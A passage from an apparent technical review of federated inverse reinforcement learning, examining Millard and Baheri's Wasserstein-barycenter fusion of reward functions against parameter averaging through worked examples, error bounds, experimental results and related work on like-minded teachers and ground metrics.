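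where H is the entropy of the transport plan, which is high when the plan spreads mass over many routes, and ε sets how much that spreading counts. The best plan for the smoothed problem always has the form

γ(x,y) = u(x) K(x,y) v(y), with K(x,y) = exp(−d(x,y)²/ε).

The computer therefore only has to find one multiplier for each row and one for each column of the table γ. With ε = 0.5 and places one step apart, K is 1 for sand that stays where it is, 0.135 for sand that moves one place and 0.0003 for sand that moves two.

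Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the distance between two known arrangements by starting from K and rescaling each row to sum to the mass that should leave that place. This generally makes the column sums wrong, so the algorithm then rescales each column to sum to the mass that should arrive there. That disturbs the row sums again, though less than before, and the algorithm repeats both steps until the errors are negligible.

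A barycenter is harder to compute because one of the two arrangements is unknown. *Iterative Bregman Projections for Regularized Transportation Problems* (2014) extends the algorithm to this case. The server keeps one table per client, with a row for every place in the barycenter and a column for every place in that client's distribution. It first rescales each table's columns to match the client's distribution. The tables still have different row sums, so they imply different barycenters. The server therefore takes the weighted geometric mean of the row sums at each place and rescales every table's rows to match it. For two clients with equal weights, this mean is the square root of the product of the two row sums. The server then returns to the columns and repeats both steps until all the tables have the same row sums, which are the barycenter.

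In the five-place example with ε = 0.5, the first pass gives (0.09, 0.20, 0.14, 0.20, 0.09), which still peaks at places 2 and 4 and does not sum to one. Further passes move the peak to the middle, and the values settle at about (0.07, 0.15, 0.55, 0.15, 0.07). The entropy term blurs the result, so place 3 gets less mass than in the exact solution, where it has at least 0.6. A larger ε would flatten the result further, towards equal mass everywhere. A smaller ε would sharpen it, but Peyré shows that the iterations then converge more slowly.

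Millard and Baheri used ε = 0.5 in all four of their control tasks, with 50 barycenter updates of 10 Sinkhorn iterations each. The amount of blur this ε produces depends on the units of the ground metric. If distances in the five-place example were measured in half-steps, their squares would be four times as large, and the same ε would blur the result much less. Millard and Baheri report that where demonstrations are sparse, the fused reward tends to be too smooth or to drift towards the flat distribution that the entropy term favours.

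### Back to a reward function

The barycenter p̄ is a distribution, while the robot needs a reward function. The server undoes the shift and the normalisation by computing

r̄ = Z p̄ − σ.

With Z = 1.5, the evenly split grid barycenter becomes (0, 0.05, 0.9, 0.05, 0), and the Sinkhorn version becomes roughly (0.01, 0.13, 0.73, 0.13, 0.01).

A's and B's totals were both 1.5, so Z was easy to choose here. In general the clients' totals differ, and the theorem that bounds the method's error sets Z to the total of the *true* reward function after the shift. The server doesn't know that total and can't learn it from behaviour, because behaviour doesn't determine the scale of a reward function. The mean of the clients' totals is an obvious substitute, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

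A wrong Z doesn't always change the best policy. If the server used 3 instead of 1.5, the result would be (0.1, 0.2, 1.9, 0.2, 0.1), which is twice the earlier reward function plus a constant of 0.1. Doubling the rewards doesn't change the best policy, and adding a constant can change it only when episodes can end early, as they do in Millard and Baheri's grid world when the robot hits an obstacle.

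In the last step, the server looks for the parameter vector whose reward function comes closest to r̄, in the sense of least squares:

θ̂ = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ r̄,

where Φ is the table of features, with one row per grid point. If there is a separate feature for every place, the fit is exact. With fewer features, it can undo most of what the barycenter did. Suppose A's and B's reward functions use only two features, one that equals 1 at place 2 and one that equals 1 at place 4. These are enough to express both original reward functions, but no choice of weights can give place 3 a reward. The least-squares fit to (0, 0.05, 0.9, 0.05, 0) is θ̂ = (0.05, 0.05), so the peak vanishes and two faint copies of the original goals remain. Averaging would have given (0.5, 0.5). The two results rank policies identically, and the barycenter has changed nothing except the scale.

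Averaging doesn't have this problem, because its result can always be expressed in the shared features. Millard and Baheri's grid world has only two features, the distance to the goal and the distance to the nearest obstacle. The fused reward function there is a weighted sum of these two distances, however complex the barycenter is, so the transport calculation only chooses two weights. Their continuous tasks use 64 features, each of which responds to one region of the grid, so the fused reward function can preserve more of the barycenter's shape.

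### What the added constant does

The shift σ looks like a technicality, but it has a large effect on the result. Before dividing by the total, A's pile at place 2 occupies the levels from σ to 1 + 2σ, and B's pile at place 4 occupies those from 3σ to 1 + 4σ. The midpoint is place 3 wherever these ranges overlap, which is from 3σ to 1 + 2σ. The total is 1 + 5σ, so the share of the mass that the barycenter on the line puts at place 3 is

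(1 − σ)/(1 + 5σ), for σ up to 1.

The share is 1 as σ approaches 0, 0.6 at σ = 0.1, 0.14 at σ = 0.5 and zero at σ = 1.

This happens because optimal transport here minimizes mass times squared distance. With σ = 1, A's arrangement is (1, 2, 1, 1, 1)/6 and B's is (1, 1, 1, 2, 1)/6. Moving a sixth of the mass from place 2 to place 4 would turn A's into B's, with a total of 4/6. Moving a sixth from place 2 to place 3 and another sixth from place 3 to place 4 gives the same result with a total of only 2/6. The midpoints of these two moves are 2½ and 3½, so no mass lands on place 3. The thicker the layer of sand everywhere, the more often a chain of short moves can replace a long one.

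On the grid, after the server converts the result back into rewards and splits the half-places evenly, the fused reward function is

(0, σ/2, 1 − σ, σ/2, 0) for σ up to 1.

This is a blend of a single peak in the middle and the ordinary average, and σ is the average's share. For σ ≥ 1, the two rules agree exactly.

The server can't always choose a small σ, because σ must make every entry positive. Suppose place 5 is the top of a staircase, and A and B both give it a reward of −1. Then σ must be greater than 1, and the fused reward function on the grid, with the same even splitting, is (0, ½, 0, ½, −1), which is the average again. The staircase penalty therefore determines how the server combines A's and B's goals, even though they agree about the staircase. This may be common, because many practical reward functions include large penalties, such as those for collisions. Millard and Baheri's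 list of settings includes the value of ε but not that of σ.

Adding a constant to both reward functions has the same effect as raising σ by that constant. In a task that never ends, behaviour gives IRL no evidence about the constant. If the features can represent such a constant, two pairs of clients could have reward functions with identical best policies and still get different barycenters, one with a peak at place 3 and one without. The two pairs' averages would differ only by the constant.

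Geophysicists met the same problem earlier. They infer the structure of the ground by comparing simulated vibrations with recorded ones, and these signals take both positive and negative values. Engquist and Yang (2018), in *Seismic Inversion and the Data Normalization for Optimal Transport*, examine several ways to turn such signals into distributions, including adding a constant and dividing by the total. They point out that the added constant can make transport local, as in the chain of short moves above, which can trap the search for a good match. Even so, this method worked remarkably well on large realistic examples, while squaring the signals, which has better theoretical properties, did poorly. One reason they give is that seismic recordings average to zero after standard processing. Adding the same constant to two recordings therefore leaves them with equal totals, and an event that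 appears in both keeps the same size in both after the division. This reason doesn't carry over to learned reward functions, whose totals can differ.

Engquist and Yang earlier tried transporting the positive and negative parts of a signal separately, and found that this makes the derivatives discontinuous. That is a problem for an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts a simulated signal, but a server can fuse finished reward functions without those derivatives, so the objection may not apply. In the staircase example, separate transport would give a single peak at place 3 and leave the penalty at place 5.

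### Memory

The table K has a row and a column for every grid point, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of points. The pendulum grid has 3,360 points, so its table holds 11.3 million numbers and takes about 90 megabytes at eight bytes each. The largest grid Millard and Baheri used, for a two-link pendulum called Acrobot, had 10,125 points, which require a table of about 820 megabytes. That grid had only nine values for each angle and five for each angular velocity. Doubling the resolution of these four variables would multiply the number of points by 16 and the memory by 256, to about 210 gigabytes. The time per iteration grows at the same rate. Millard and Baheri therefore had to use coarse grids for their harder tasks, where the method did worse than averaging.

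*Massively scalable Sinkhorn distances via the Nyström method* (2018) also describes quadratic growth as inevitable for algorithms that work with the full table, but it can be avoided on a regular grid. Peyré shows that if the cost is the squared straight-line distance, K is a product of separate factors, one for each axis, which the computer can apply one after another. The pendulum grid would then need tables of 32 × 32, 21 × 21 and 5 × 5, or 1,490 numbers in place of 11.3 million. Millard and Baheri's grids have the right shape for this, though it would work only with a ground metric that separates in the same way. Memory would grow more slowly, but the number of grid points would still multiply with every variable the designer adds.

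### Barycenters of network weights and of behaviour

Two related methods also use Wasserstein barycenters to combine what several learners have found, but they apply them to different objects.

Pereira and Amini's algorithm, FedWB, combines neural networks. It flattens a matrix of weights from each client's network into one long list, then shifts and normalises the list. It computes the barycenter of the clients' lists and converts the result back using the averages of the clients' shifts and totals. In their cart-balancing experiment, the networks estimate the long-run value of each action, and the clients and server repeat the fusion throughout training. FedWB learned faster than averaging at first, but averaging later caught up.

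The arithmetic closely resembles Millard and Baheri's, but the distances mean something different. Moving mass from place 2 to place 3 in a fused reward function corresponds to a short step in the world, whereas positions 2 and 3 in a flattened matrix are neighbours only because the program stores those weights next to each other. Reordering the hidden units can therefore change the barycenter, even though it doesn't change the network's output.

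*Wasserstein-Barycenter Consensus for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Baheri, 2025) takes the barycenter of behaviour among agents learning to act as a team. Each agent has a *visitation measure*, which records how often it is in each state and takes each action. These frequencies are non-negative and sum to one, so they need no shift. In every round, the algorithm computes the barycenter of the agents' visitation measures and trains each agent to earn reward while keeping its own measure close to the barycenter. The ground metric adds the distance between states to 0.8 times the distance between actions.

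In one test, three agents had to reach targets without colliding. When trained independently, they favoured different actions in the same state: moving right (with probability 0.42), staying put (0.63) and moving up (0.58). With the barycenter penalty, all three favoured moving right, with probabilities between 0.51 and 0.60, and the team earned roughly twice the reward. This was one small simulated task, and Baheri lists the lack of tests on standard benchmarks as a limitation.

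The agents in this experiment are given the team's reward function, and the barycenter only coordinates how they pursue it, so this method can't reveal what a group of demonstrators wants. Two demonstrators with the same goal may also have very different visitation measures because their surroundings differ, as with the household whose laundry rack blocked the hallway. A barycenter of their behaviour would blend the detour with the direct route. In Millard and Baheri's method, by contrast, each client tries to account for its own surroundings before the server combines anything.

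## Which rule recovers a shared goal more accurately?

If every client pursues the same true reward function r*, the better rule is the one whose result is closer to r*. Millard and Baheri prove a limit on the barycenter's error but nothing about the average's error, so they have not proved their abstract's claim that the barycenter is more faithful than parameter averaging. Their assumptions imply a tighter limit on the average's error. In their experiments, the barycenter did better than averaging in small grid worlds and on two simple control tasks, but worse on two harder ones.

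### A limit on the barycenter's error

Theorem 1 in Millard and Baheri assumes that all clients share one finite grid of states and actions, one ground metric and one set of features, none of them redundant. It also assumes that each client's own IRL has worked fairly well: the absolute errors in client i's reward function, added up over the whole grid, come to at most εᵢ. (This εᵢ is unrelated to the ε that sets the smoothing in Sinkhorn's algorithm.) The server computes the exact barycenter with weights αᵢ and converts it back into a reward function r̄, using the total of the true reward. Then

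‖r̄ − r*‖₂ ≤ C (Σ αᵢεᵢ)^½, where C = 2√2 · D · Z(r*) / (δ√Z_min).

The left side is the square root of the summed squared errors over the grid. D and δ are the largest and smallest distances between distinct grid points. Z(r*) is the sum of the true reward's entries after the server adds the constant σ to each one. Z_min is the smallest such sum among the clients' reward functions and the true one.

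The proof follows the clients' errors through the algorithm. Normalising turns a total error of εᵢ into a total difference of at most 2εᵢ/Z_min between client i's distribution pᵢ and the true one, p*. Half of that difference is misplaced mass, and moving one unit of mass costs at most D², so

W₂²(pᵢ, p*) ≤ D²εᵢ/Z_min.

The next step shows that the barycenter p̄ can't be much further from the truth than the clients are. By the triangle inequality, its distance from p* is at most its distance from any client plus that client's distance from p*. Squaring this and averaging over the clients gives

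W₂²(p̄, p*) ≤ 2 Σ αᵢW₂²(p̄, pᵢ) + 2 Σ αᵢW₂²(pᵢ, p*).

The barycenter is by definition the distribution that minimizes the first sum, so the first sum can't exceed the second, and the total is at most 4 Σ αᵢW₂²(pᵢ, p*). All misplaced mass has to move at least δ, so a small Wasserstein distance means little mass is misplaced. Multiplying by Z(r*) converts this back to an error in reward. If the server then fits a parameter vector to r̄, the bound on the parameter error is the same expression times a constant that depends on the features.

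This limit is loose in the example of five places in a row. Suppose the true goal is place 3, but A puts it at place 2 and B at place 4, so each client's total error is 2. With σ = 0.1, D = 4 and δ = 1, the theorem's upper limit on the error is 19.6. The actual error of the evenly split grid barycenter, (0, 0.05, 0.9, 0.05, 0), is 0.12. No barycenter could have an error above 2.1 here, because there is a maximum amount by which two distributions can differ.

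In general, the theorem rules something out only if the clients' average total error is below a fraction δ²/(4D²) of Z_min. This fraction is 1.6% for the five places and at most 0.035% for a 20 × 20 grid with neighbouring squares one unit apart.

The assumption about εᵢ is also strong. Behaviour doesn't fully determine the reward, so a client with unlimited data may still return a function far from r*. Rolland and colleagues show that restricting the reward to a few features makes it easier to identify, which helps in simple tasks. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) found in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* that watching less skilled experts alongside an optimal one can greatly shrink the set of rewards that fit. A client that sees only its own demonstrator can't narrow the set this way.

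Theorem 1 covers the exact barycenter, but the experiments use the smoothed one. If every client sent the same pile at place 3, the exact barycenter would return it unchanged, while the smoothed version with ε = 0.5 would move about a fifth of it to the neighbouring places.

Theorem 2 limits how much return a robot can lose by optimising an inaccurate reward function. If two reward functions differ by at most m at every grid point, a policy's expected discounted returns under them differ by at most m/(1−γ). A robot that optimises the wrong function can therefore lose at most 2m/(1−γ), because it may overrate its own policy by m/(1−γ) and underrate the best policy by the same amount. With γ = 0.99 and m = 0.1, the limit is 20. The limit applies to any approximate reward function, however the server obtained it, so it doesn't favour either rule.

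### A tighter limit for the average

Millard and Baheri don't derive a limit for averaging, but their assumption about εᵢ gives one in a single line:

‖Σ αᵢrᵢ − r*‖₁ = ‖Σ αᵢ(rᵢ − r*)‖₁ ≤ Σ αᵢεᵢ.

Here rᵢ is client i's reward function, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute errors. Averaging the reward functions also averages their errors, and errors in opposite directions cancel, so the total error can't exceed the clients' average total error. The square root of the summed squared errors is never larger than the sum of absolute errors, so the same limit holds in the measure that Theorem 1 uses. If the clients' average total error is 0.01 in the five-place example, the averaged reward function's error is at most 0.01, whereas the limit in Theorem 1 for the barycenter is 1.39.

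Part of this gap comes from the last step of the published proof, which is weaker than it needs to be when errors are small. Each unit of misplaced mass costs at least δ² to move, so W₂² ≥ δ² · TV, where TV, the total variation distance, is the amount of misplaced mass. Using this inequality removes the square root:

‖r̄ − r*‖₁ ≤ 8 (D/δ)² (Z(r*)/Z_min) Σ αᵢεᵢ.

Because D is at least δ and Z(r*) is at least Z_min, the sharpened limit is at least eight times the average's limit. In the theorem's own measure of error, the factor of 8 becomes 4√2, or about 5.7. With five places, (D/δ)² is 16, so either factor becomes 16 times larger.

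When the clients' errors are large, the square root grows more slowly than Σ αᵢεᵢ, so the limit in Theorem 1 eventually falls below the average's, but only where both limits exceed any error the barycenter could have. The theorem therefore does not support the claim in the abstract. It also does not show that averaging is more accurate in practice, because a limit describes the worst case, and the rule with the looser limit can still have the smaller error. For example, when A and B are one step off on either side, the average (0, ½, 0, ½, 0) has an error of 1.22, ten times the barycenter's.

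### Errors of place and errors of size

A and B had the right height for the goal but put it in the wrong place. Suppose instead that the true reward function has two equal goals, (0, 1, 0, 1, 0), and that each client finds both but overestimates one and underestimates the other. A learns (0, 1.5, 0, 0.5, 0) and B learns (0, 0.5, 0, 1.5, 0). Averaging them recovers the true reward function exactly. The barycenter with σ = 0.1 matches A's surplus at place 2 with B's surplus at place 4 and puts that reward halfway between them, which gives (0, 0.55, 0.9, 0.55, 0) on the grid. Its highest reward is at place 3, where the true reward is zero.

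This example meets every assumption of Theorem 1, so those assumptions don't imply that the barycenter is always more accurate. Which rule is more accurate depends on the kind of errors the clients make.

Statisticians call changes in a curve's height *amplitude variation* and sideways shifts or stretches *phase variation* (*Amplitude-Phase Analysis of the COVID-19 Point Process and the Early Countermeasures*, 2026). In *Minimax convergence rate for estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of random measures*, Bigot, Gouet and colleagues (2016) simulated phase variation by making 100 copies of a standard bell curve, each shifted by up to 2 in either direction and stretched or squeezed by up to 20%.

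The barycenter of such copies is a bell curve with the average shift and stretch, so it approaches the original as the number of copies grows. In their set-up, the ordinary average instead approaches a wider curve, with a standard deviation of about 1.53 compared with 1 for the original.

The barycenter recovers the original only if the distortions cancel out. *Distribution's template estimate with Wasserstein metrics* (2011) proves this for a broad family of distortions. If they don't cancel, the barycenter approaches the original with the average distortion applied, and we can't tell from the data how far that is from the original itself. For example, if most household robots place the dock a little too far left, their barycenter will too.

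Averaging has a similar guarantee for errors of size. If the clients' parameter vectors are θ* plus independent errors that average to zero, the typical error of the mean falls with the square root of the number of clients, so with 20 clients it is about 4.5 times smaller than one client's. Neither limit in the last section reflects this, since both allow for clients who all err in the same direction. This can happen in IRL, for example because the penalty on the length of θ pulls every client's weights towards zero.

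Linear IRL can get the location of a reward peak wrong, as well as its size, even though its features are fixed. When each feature responds to one small region, errors in several weights can together move the peak. For example, a robot on a slippery floor might often stop just short of the dock, and a learner that models the floor badly might then reward the spot where it stopped. Millard and Baheri don't measure how common such errors are.

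### Grid worlds and weak clients

Millard and Baheri's first experiments use square grids in which a robot has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Each client has its own arrangement of obstacles and a chance of slipping drawn at random between 0 and 10%. After fusing the clients' reward functions, they measured how often the resulting policies succeeded, both in the clients' own environments and in unseen ones. The table gives the mean success rates in per cent, with standard deviations.

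| Grid | Clients | Average, own | Barycenter, own | Average, unseen | Barycenter, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 3 | 85.1 ± 11.9 | 90.5 ± 9.8 | 78.4 ± 7.3 | 82.6 ± 8.1 |
| 10 × 10 | 10 | 81.6 ± 14.2 | 89.1 ± 10.7 | 76.1 ± 8.0 | 80.3 ± 9.9 |
| 20 × 20 | 20 | 73.5 ± 14.5 | 76.4 ± 13.4 | 75.3 ± 23.0 | 81.4 ± 19.0 |

The barycenter did better than parameter averaging in all six comparisons, by 2.9 to 7.5 percentage points. Averaging hardly helped in the clients' own environments, where it scored within a percentage point of the clients' unfused reward functions (84.2%, 80.9% and 73.7%). Millard and Baheri's statement that the barycenter's gains were largest on the 20 × 20 grid, which had the most varied clients, is true only of unseen environments. In the clients' own environments, the gain on that grid was the smallest of the three.

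The standard deviations are larger than the gaps between the two rules, and the paper doesn't specify whether they measure variation between clients or between repeated runs. If they measure variation between clients, much of the spread may come from some layouts being harder than others, which would affect both rules alike. Comparing the two rules client by client would then be far more precise than the table suggests, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

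The reward functions have only two weights. Several clients had learned the wrong sign for the weight on distance to the nearest obstacle, so their reward functions favored moving toward obstacles. The barycenter gave a fused weight with the right sign, which is an improvement, but other methods might have chosen the two weights equally well.

One alternative is to scale every client's vector to the same length before averaging, as the heart-transplant study did. The barycenter method has its own normalising step, while the average in these experiments used the raw vectors, so the barycenter's gains could come partly from normalising and only partly from transport. An experiment that normalised the reward functions and then averaged them would separate the two effects.

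In a second experiment, Millard and Baheri tested whether badly trained clients spoil the result. They used ten clients on a 5 × 5 grid, cut short the IRL training of none, a quarter or half of them, and ran each case three times.

| Undertrained clients | Average, own | Barycenter, own | Average, unseen | Barycenter, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 ± 3.1 | 82.0 ± 2.0 | 86.4 ± 1.9 | 88.3 ± 2.2 |
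| A quarter | 84.4 ± 3.4 | 86.2 ± 3.2 | 84.8 ± 2.8 | 85.5 ± 3.0 |
| Half | 80.2 ± 7.9 | 85.3 ± 2.8 | 82.1 ± 0.9 | 85.7 ± 2.7 |

With half the clients undertrained, the barycenter led parameter averaging by 5.1 points in the clients' own environments and 3.5 points in unseen ones. Millard and Baheri see this as support for their theorem, where the clients' errors appear only as a weighted average, so one weak client can't dominate. The limit for parameter averaging has the same property, so the theorem doesn't predict the difference between the rules.

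With only three runs, the results could also owe a lot to chance. If the runs for the two rules were independent, the 5.1-point gap has a standard error of about 4.9 points. In the clients' own environments, both rules did better with a quarter of the clients undertrained than with none, which suggests that chance alone can produce differences of a few points. The gap in unseen environments is about twice its standard error, which is somewhat stronger evidence.

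### Pendulums, carts and landers

Millard and Baheri then moved to four standard simulations with continuous motion: Pendulum, where a motor must hold a rod upright; CartPole, where a moving cart must balance a pole; LunarLander, where a craft must land in gusty wind; and Acrobot, where a two-link pendulum must swing itself up. Each task had six clients with slightly different physics. In Pendulum, each successive client had a stronger motor, more damping and higher gravity. The demonstrators were trained programs. The researchers used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train new policies on the fused reward function, with ten random seeds, and tracked the return under the task's real reward.

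The barycenter produced higher returns than averaging on Pendulum and CartPole. It had no advantage on LunarLander and Acrobot, and Millard and Baheri write that with coarse grids their method did noticeably worse than averaging. They report all four results as learning curves, without a table of final returns.

They blame the failures on the coarse grids they had to use because memory was limited. This is convincing for LunarLander, where the grid had five values for each coordinate of position and velocity but only one each for the craft's angle, turning rate and leg contact with the ground. The server therefore couldn't distinguish an upright craft from a tilted one during fusion. The parameter average doesn't use a grid, so it didn't have this problem.

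The coarse grid doesn't fully explain the Acrobot result, because CartPole's grid was about as coarse, with only five to seven values per variable, and the barycenter did well there. Another possible cause is that the programs that demonstrated Acrobot weren't very good at it. They had trained for 5,000 steps, compared with 50,000 for Pendulum and 200,000 for CartPole.

CartPole may also be an easy test for a method that smooths too much. Its real reward is 1 for every step until the pole falls, which is the same everywhere on the grid. Smoothing makes the fused reward closer to constant, which on this task brings it closer to the real one, provided the constant is positive. Pendulum has a single target position. None of the tasks resembles the two-goal example, where the barycenter peaks between the goals, and in every task the clients share one real reward function by design.

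Millard and Baheri presented the paper at a conference in June 2026, and as of December 2026 there appears to be no published replication or reply. *Recovering Reward Functions from Distributed Expert Demonstrations via Bi-level Maximum-likelihood Optimization* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes another method for federated IRL, in which the server aggregates the clients' work into a shared model, and analyses how fast it converges. A comparison of several fusion rules on the same tasks would be useful, especially with more clients and with reward functions that have more than one peak.

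### Teachers with noisy versions of one reward

Both fusion rules start from reward functions that the clients have already learned, so an earlier question is how much a group's behaviour can reveal about a shared reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021) study teachers whose weights are wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ, where w* is the shared truth and ηᵢ is teacher i's random error. The three researchers, two of whom also worked on the Moral Machine system, suggest that a society's members might be like-minded in this sense, each with an imperfect grasp of common moral rules.

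In this model, all the teachers act in the same environment. Each acts perfectly on their own slightly wrong weights, and the learner sees one trajectory from each. Noothigattu and colleagues compare the learner with a *uniform mixture*, a policy that picks one teacher at random at the start of each trajectory and copies that teacher throughout. The mixture's expected return under w* is the average of the teachers' returns.

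They first prove that a learner can match the mixture by matching the teachers' average feature counts, as maximum-entropy IRL does on pooled data. The guarantee requires a very large number of teachers. With three features and a discount factor of 0.95, their formula gives about 320,000 teachers to get within one point of the mixture's return with 95% confidence.

In practice, far fewer teachers seem to be enough. In the fuller version of the paper, Noothigattu and colleagues tested IRL with 50 teachers and found returns almost identical to the mixture's.

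The mixture performs only as well as its teachers do on average, so adding more imperfect teachers doesn't make its expected loss shrink. Each teacher's policy is the best one for wᵢ, so it can do worse than the best policy for w* only because of the error ηᵢ. The loss is at most ηᵢ multiplied by the difference between the two policies' feature counts. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected loss is at most proportional to σ times the number of features. (This σ is unrelated to the constant that the server adds to rewards.) Noothigattu and colleagues give an example in which the loss is that large.

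In one test, a robot fetches milk from the far corner of a room. It gains reward for passing crying babies, whom it soothes, and loses reward for passing quiet ones, whom it disturbs. The true reward weights were 1, 0.5 and −0.5. The mixture's return fell from 3.93 to 0.39 when the standard deviation of the teachers' errors rose from 0.5 to 1.

### Can a learner do better than the mixture?

Noothigattu and colleagues state a worst-case theorem that for any continuous distribution of errors, drawn independently for each weight, there is an environment in which no algorithm is guaranteed to beat the mixture. This holds even if the algorithm has infinitely many teachers and knows their policies exactly.

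The proof uses a single state with three actions. Action *a* scores 0.5 on each of two features. Action *b* scores 1 on the first feature and has a slightly or strongly negative score on the second. Action *c* has the same scores reversed. If the two features matter equally, *a* is the best action, but a teacher who overrates the first feature chooses *b* and one who overrates the second chooses *c*. With suitable numbers, exactly a third of the teachers choose each action.

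The proof then adds four more features that repeat the pattern with the actions' roles exchanged. Action *a* is best if only the first pair of features matters, *b* if only the second does, and *c* if only the third does. According to the proof, a third of the teachers choose each action in every case, so the data can't show which pair matters. Any algorithm must give at least one action a probability of a third or less. If that action is the best one, the algorithm does no better than choosing a teacher at random.

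This proof has a gap because it leaves out some of the errors the theorem assumes. The theorem assumes errors in every weight, so teachers also have small random weights on the four features that don't matter. If the errors are normally distributed, including these weights makes the three actions' scores vary equally and symmetrically. The best action has a higher average score, so more than a third of the teachers choose it, and a learner with enough data can find it by counting the teachers' choices.

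If the learner knows the error distribution, the theorem as stated fails for any distribution that allows errors close to zero. The average of the teachers' returns, with each return measured by that teacher's own weights, is a convex function of w*, and its slope depends only on how many teachers follow each policy. If two candidates for w* led to the same mix of policies, the function would be a straight line between them, so the best policy for one would also be best for the other.

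The argument does hold if teachers instead err only about the features that matter and agree that the others are worthless. A learner who doesn't know which features matter then sees three equal groups whatever the truth is. In that environment, neither fusion rule is guaranteed to beat the mixture, because both depend on the same behaviour. Clients in different environments might still avoid the problem, since Rolland and colleagues showed that differences in dynamics can help identify a shared reward.

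The example with two features and three actions shows that the most popular choice can be wrong. Noothigattu and colleagues simulated 500 teachers in versions of it where fewer than a third chose the best action, and picking the most popular action nearly always failed. They also tested an algorithm that knows the distribution of the teachers' errors and looks for the true weights that would best explain the share of teachers who chose each action. It found the best action every time, except when hardly any teachers chose that action or the errors were very large.

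### What it takes to outperform the average teacher

That algorithm did well because it had a model of teachers' errors. Beliaev and Pedarsani reach a similar conclusion for demonstrators who differ in skill. They prove that ordinary maximum-entropy IRL on pooled demonstrations earns exactly the demonstrators' average return when each contributes equally many trajectories. Their own method estimates the shared reward along with each demonstrator's rationality parameter and error in perceiving the reward.

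In grid-world tests with five demonstrators, Beliaev and Pedarsani's method improved the return by 30.3% on average over ordinary IRL. On a version of LunarLander with careless and misguided demonstrators, it reached 1.28 times the return of the best demonstrator, while a comparable method that treats all demonstrators alike reached 0.68 times. They can't guarantee that the method finds the true reward, because the true reward is only one of several that fit best.

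A model can sometimes outperform the people it learns from without estimating anything about them individually. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained one language model on records of chess games by players rated up to 1,000 and another on games by players rated up to 1,300. They prove, for an idealised case, that a model that reproduces the players' mix of moves can't outperform the best of them. But when the models almost always played the move to which they gave the highest probability, both reached a rating of about 1,500. Choosing the most likely move works like a majority vote, because players who would have avoided a blunder outvote the one who made it. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in its data.

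*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) notes that voting works in this way as long as the experts' errors are uncorrelated. In the three-action example, the errors are correlated. A teacher who misjudges the features always errs towards *b* or *c*, and when enough teachers do so, the best action, *a*, loses the vote. If the server had each teacher's actual weights, and their errors averaged to zero, parameter averaging would recover w* and select *a*. A teacher's choice of a single action reveals much less than the weights would, so each client's local IRL has to infer the rest before the server can apply either rule.

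## What does each rule return when demonstrators want different things?

Take the same five places in a row, but let A and B be groups of households. Group A, with 70% of the households, wants the robot at place 2, and group B, with 30%, wants it at place 4. Suppose the server has learned both wishes perfectly. Averaging gives (0, 0.7, 0, 0.3, 0), which keeps both peaks, but a robot that makes one choice goes to place 2 every time, whether group A has 51% of the households or 99%. The barycenter of the two peaks lies at 2.6, or at place 3 if it has to be one of the five places, and neither group asked for either location.

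The robot could also go to place 2 on 70% of days and to place 4 on the other 30%. This is a *mixture*, in which each group sometimes gets exactly what it wants. A *compromise* gives both groups something in between every time. Which is better depends on how the groups feel about places other than their favourite. The table shows each group's average reward if it gets 1 for its favourite place and 0 for any other, and if its reward is minus the squared distance from its favourite place.

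| The robot goes to | Only the exact place counts | Nearness counts |
|---|---|---|
| Place 2 every day | A: 1, B: 0 | A: 0, B: −4 |
| Place 3 every day | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −1, B: −1 |
| Place 2 on 70% of days, place 4 on 30% | A: 0.7, B: 0.3 | A: −1.2, B: −2.8 |

Both groups do better with the mixture than with place 3 if only the exact place counts, but worse if nearness counts.

Averaging reflects this difference if the learned reward functions do. In the nearness case, the weighted average of the two groups' rewards is −1 at place 3 and −1.2 at place 2, so the robot goes to place 3. In the other case, averaging can serve both groups if the robot has time to visit two places and can collect each reward only once. The robot then visits both groups' preferred places under the averaged reward function, but neither of them under a reward function with a single peak at place 3.

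### What counts as "between"

Choosing a thermostat setting resembles the nearness case. If group A wants 19 degrees and group B wants 23, the barycenter of their peaks is 20.2 degrees, which many households would accept. Averaging also gives 20.2 degrees if each group's reward falls with the square of the distance from its ideal temperature.

The two rules agree here because the barycenter of single peaks is the point that averaging would give if each group's reward were minus the squared distance from its peak. Using the barycenter therefore amounts to assuming that people mind a large departure from their ideal, as measured by the ground metric, much more than a small one, even though the groups may never have shown such a preference.

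If A and B have the same goal, the ground metric is an assumption about errors, namely that nearby places are easy to confuse, and researchers can check it. If the groups want different things, the ground metric determines how big a concession each option is, which is a value judgement. Suppose a canteen robot cooks one stew for everyone. Group A wants 200 grams of beef per portion, and group B is vegetarian. With distance measured in grams, the barycenter is 140 grams, which most vegetarians would not regard as a concession. If the designer instead makes every amount of beef equally far from none, a smaller portion is no closer to what B wants, and the barycenter is A's 200 grams.

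Researchers in optimal transport have long known how much depends on the choice of ground metric. In *Ground Metric Learning*, Cuturi and Avis (2011) describe it as the one parameter of transport distances. Practitioners had until then set it from prior knowledge, and Cuturi and Avis proposed learning it from labelled examples. In *Ground Metric Learning on Graphs*, Heitz, Bonneel and colleagues (2019) explain that mass moves between two distributions in straight lines under ordinary straight-line distance, but follows the network when distance is measured along one. For example, if someone blocks place 3 and opens a passage between places 1 and 5, the walk from place 2 to place 4 goes through the passage. The barycenter for groups A and B, measured by walking distance, is then place 1, even though neither group's preferences have changed.

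Heitz and colleagues learn the metric from snapshots of mass as it moves, such as the changing colours in a sequence of images. There is no obvious equivalent record for two groups' goals. People's choices are a more promising source. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, assume that each person has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it. They call it a strong assumption that any known distance matches human judgements of similarity, so they learn a transformation of the options under which it does. Each person's ideal point is a weighted mix of a few prototypes, but the transformation is the same for everyone. Vegetarians and meat-eaters could therefore have different ideal points but would have to share one scale of similarity. Millard and Baheri likewise assume one ground metric for all clients, which is easier to defend in their setting because their clients share a goal.

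### A midpoint that everyone rejects

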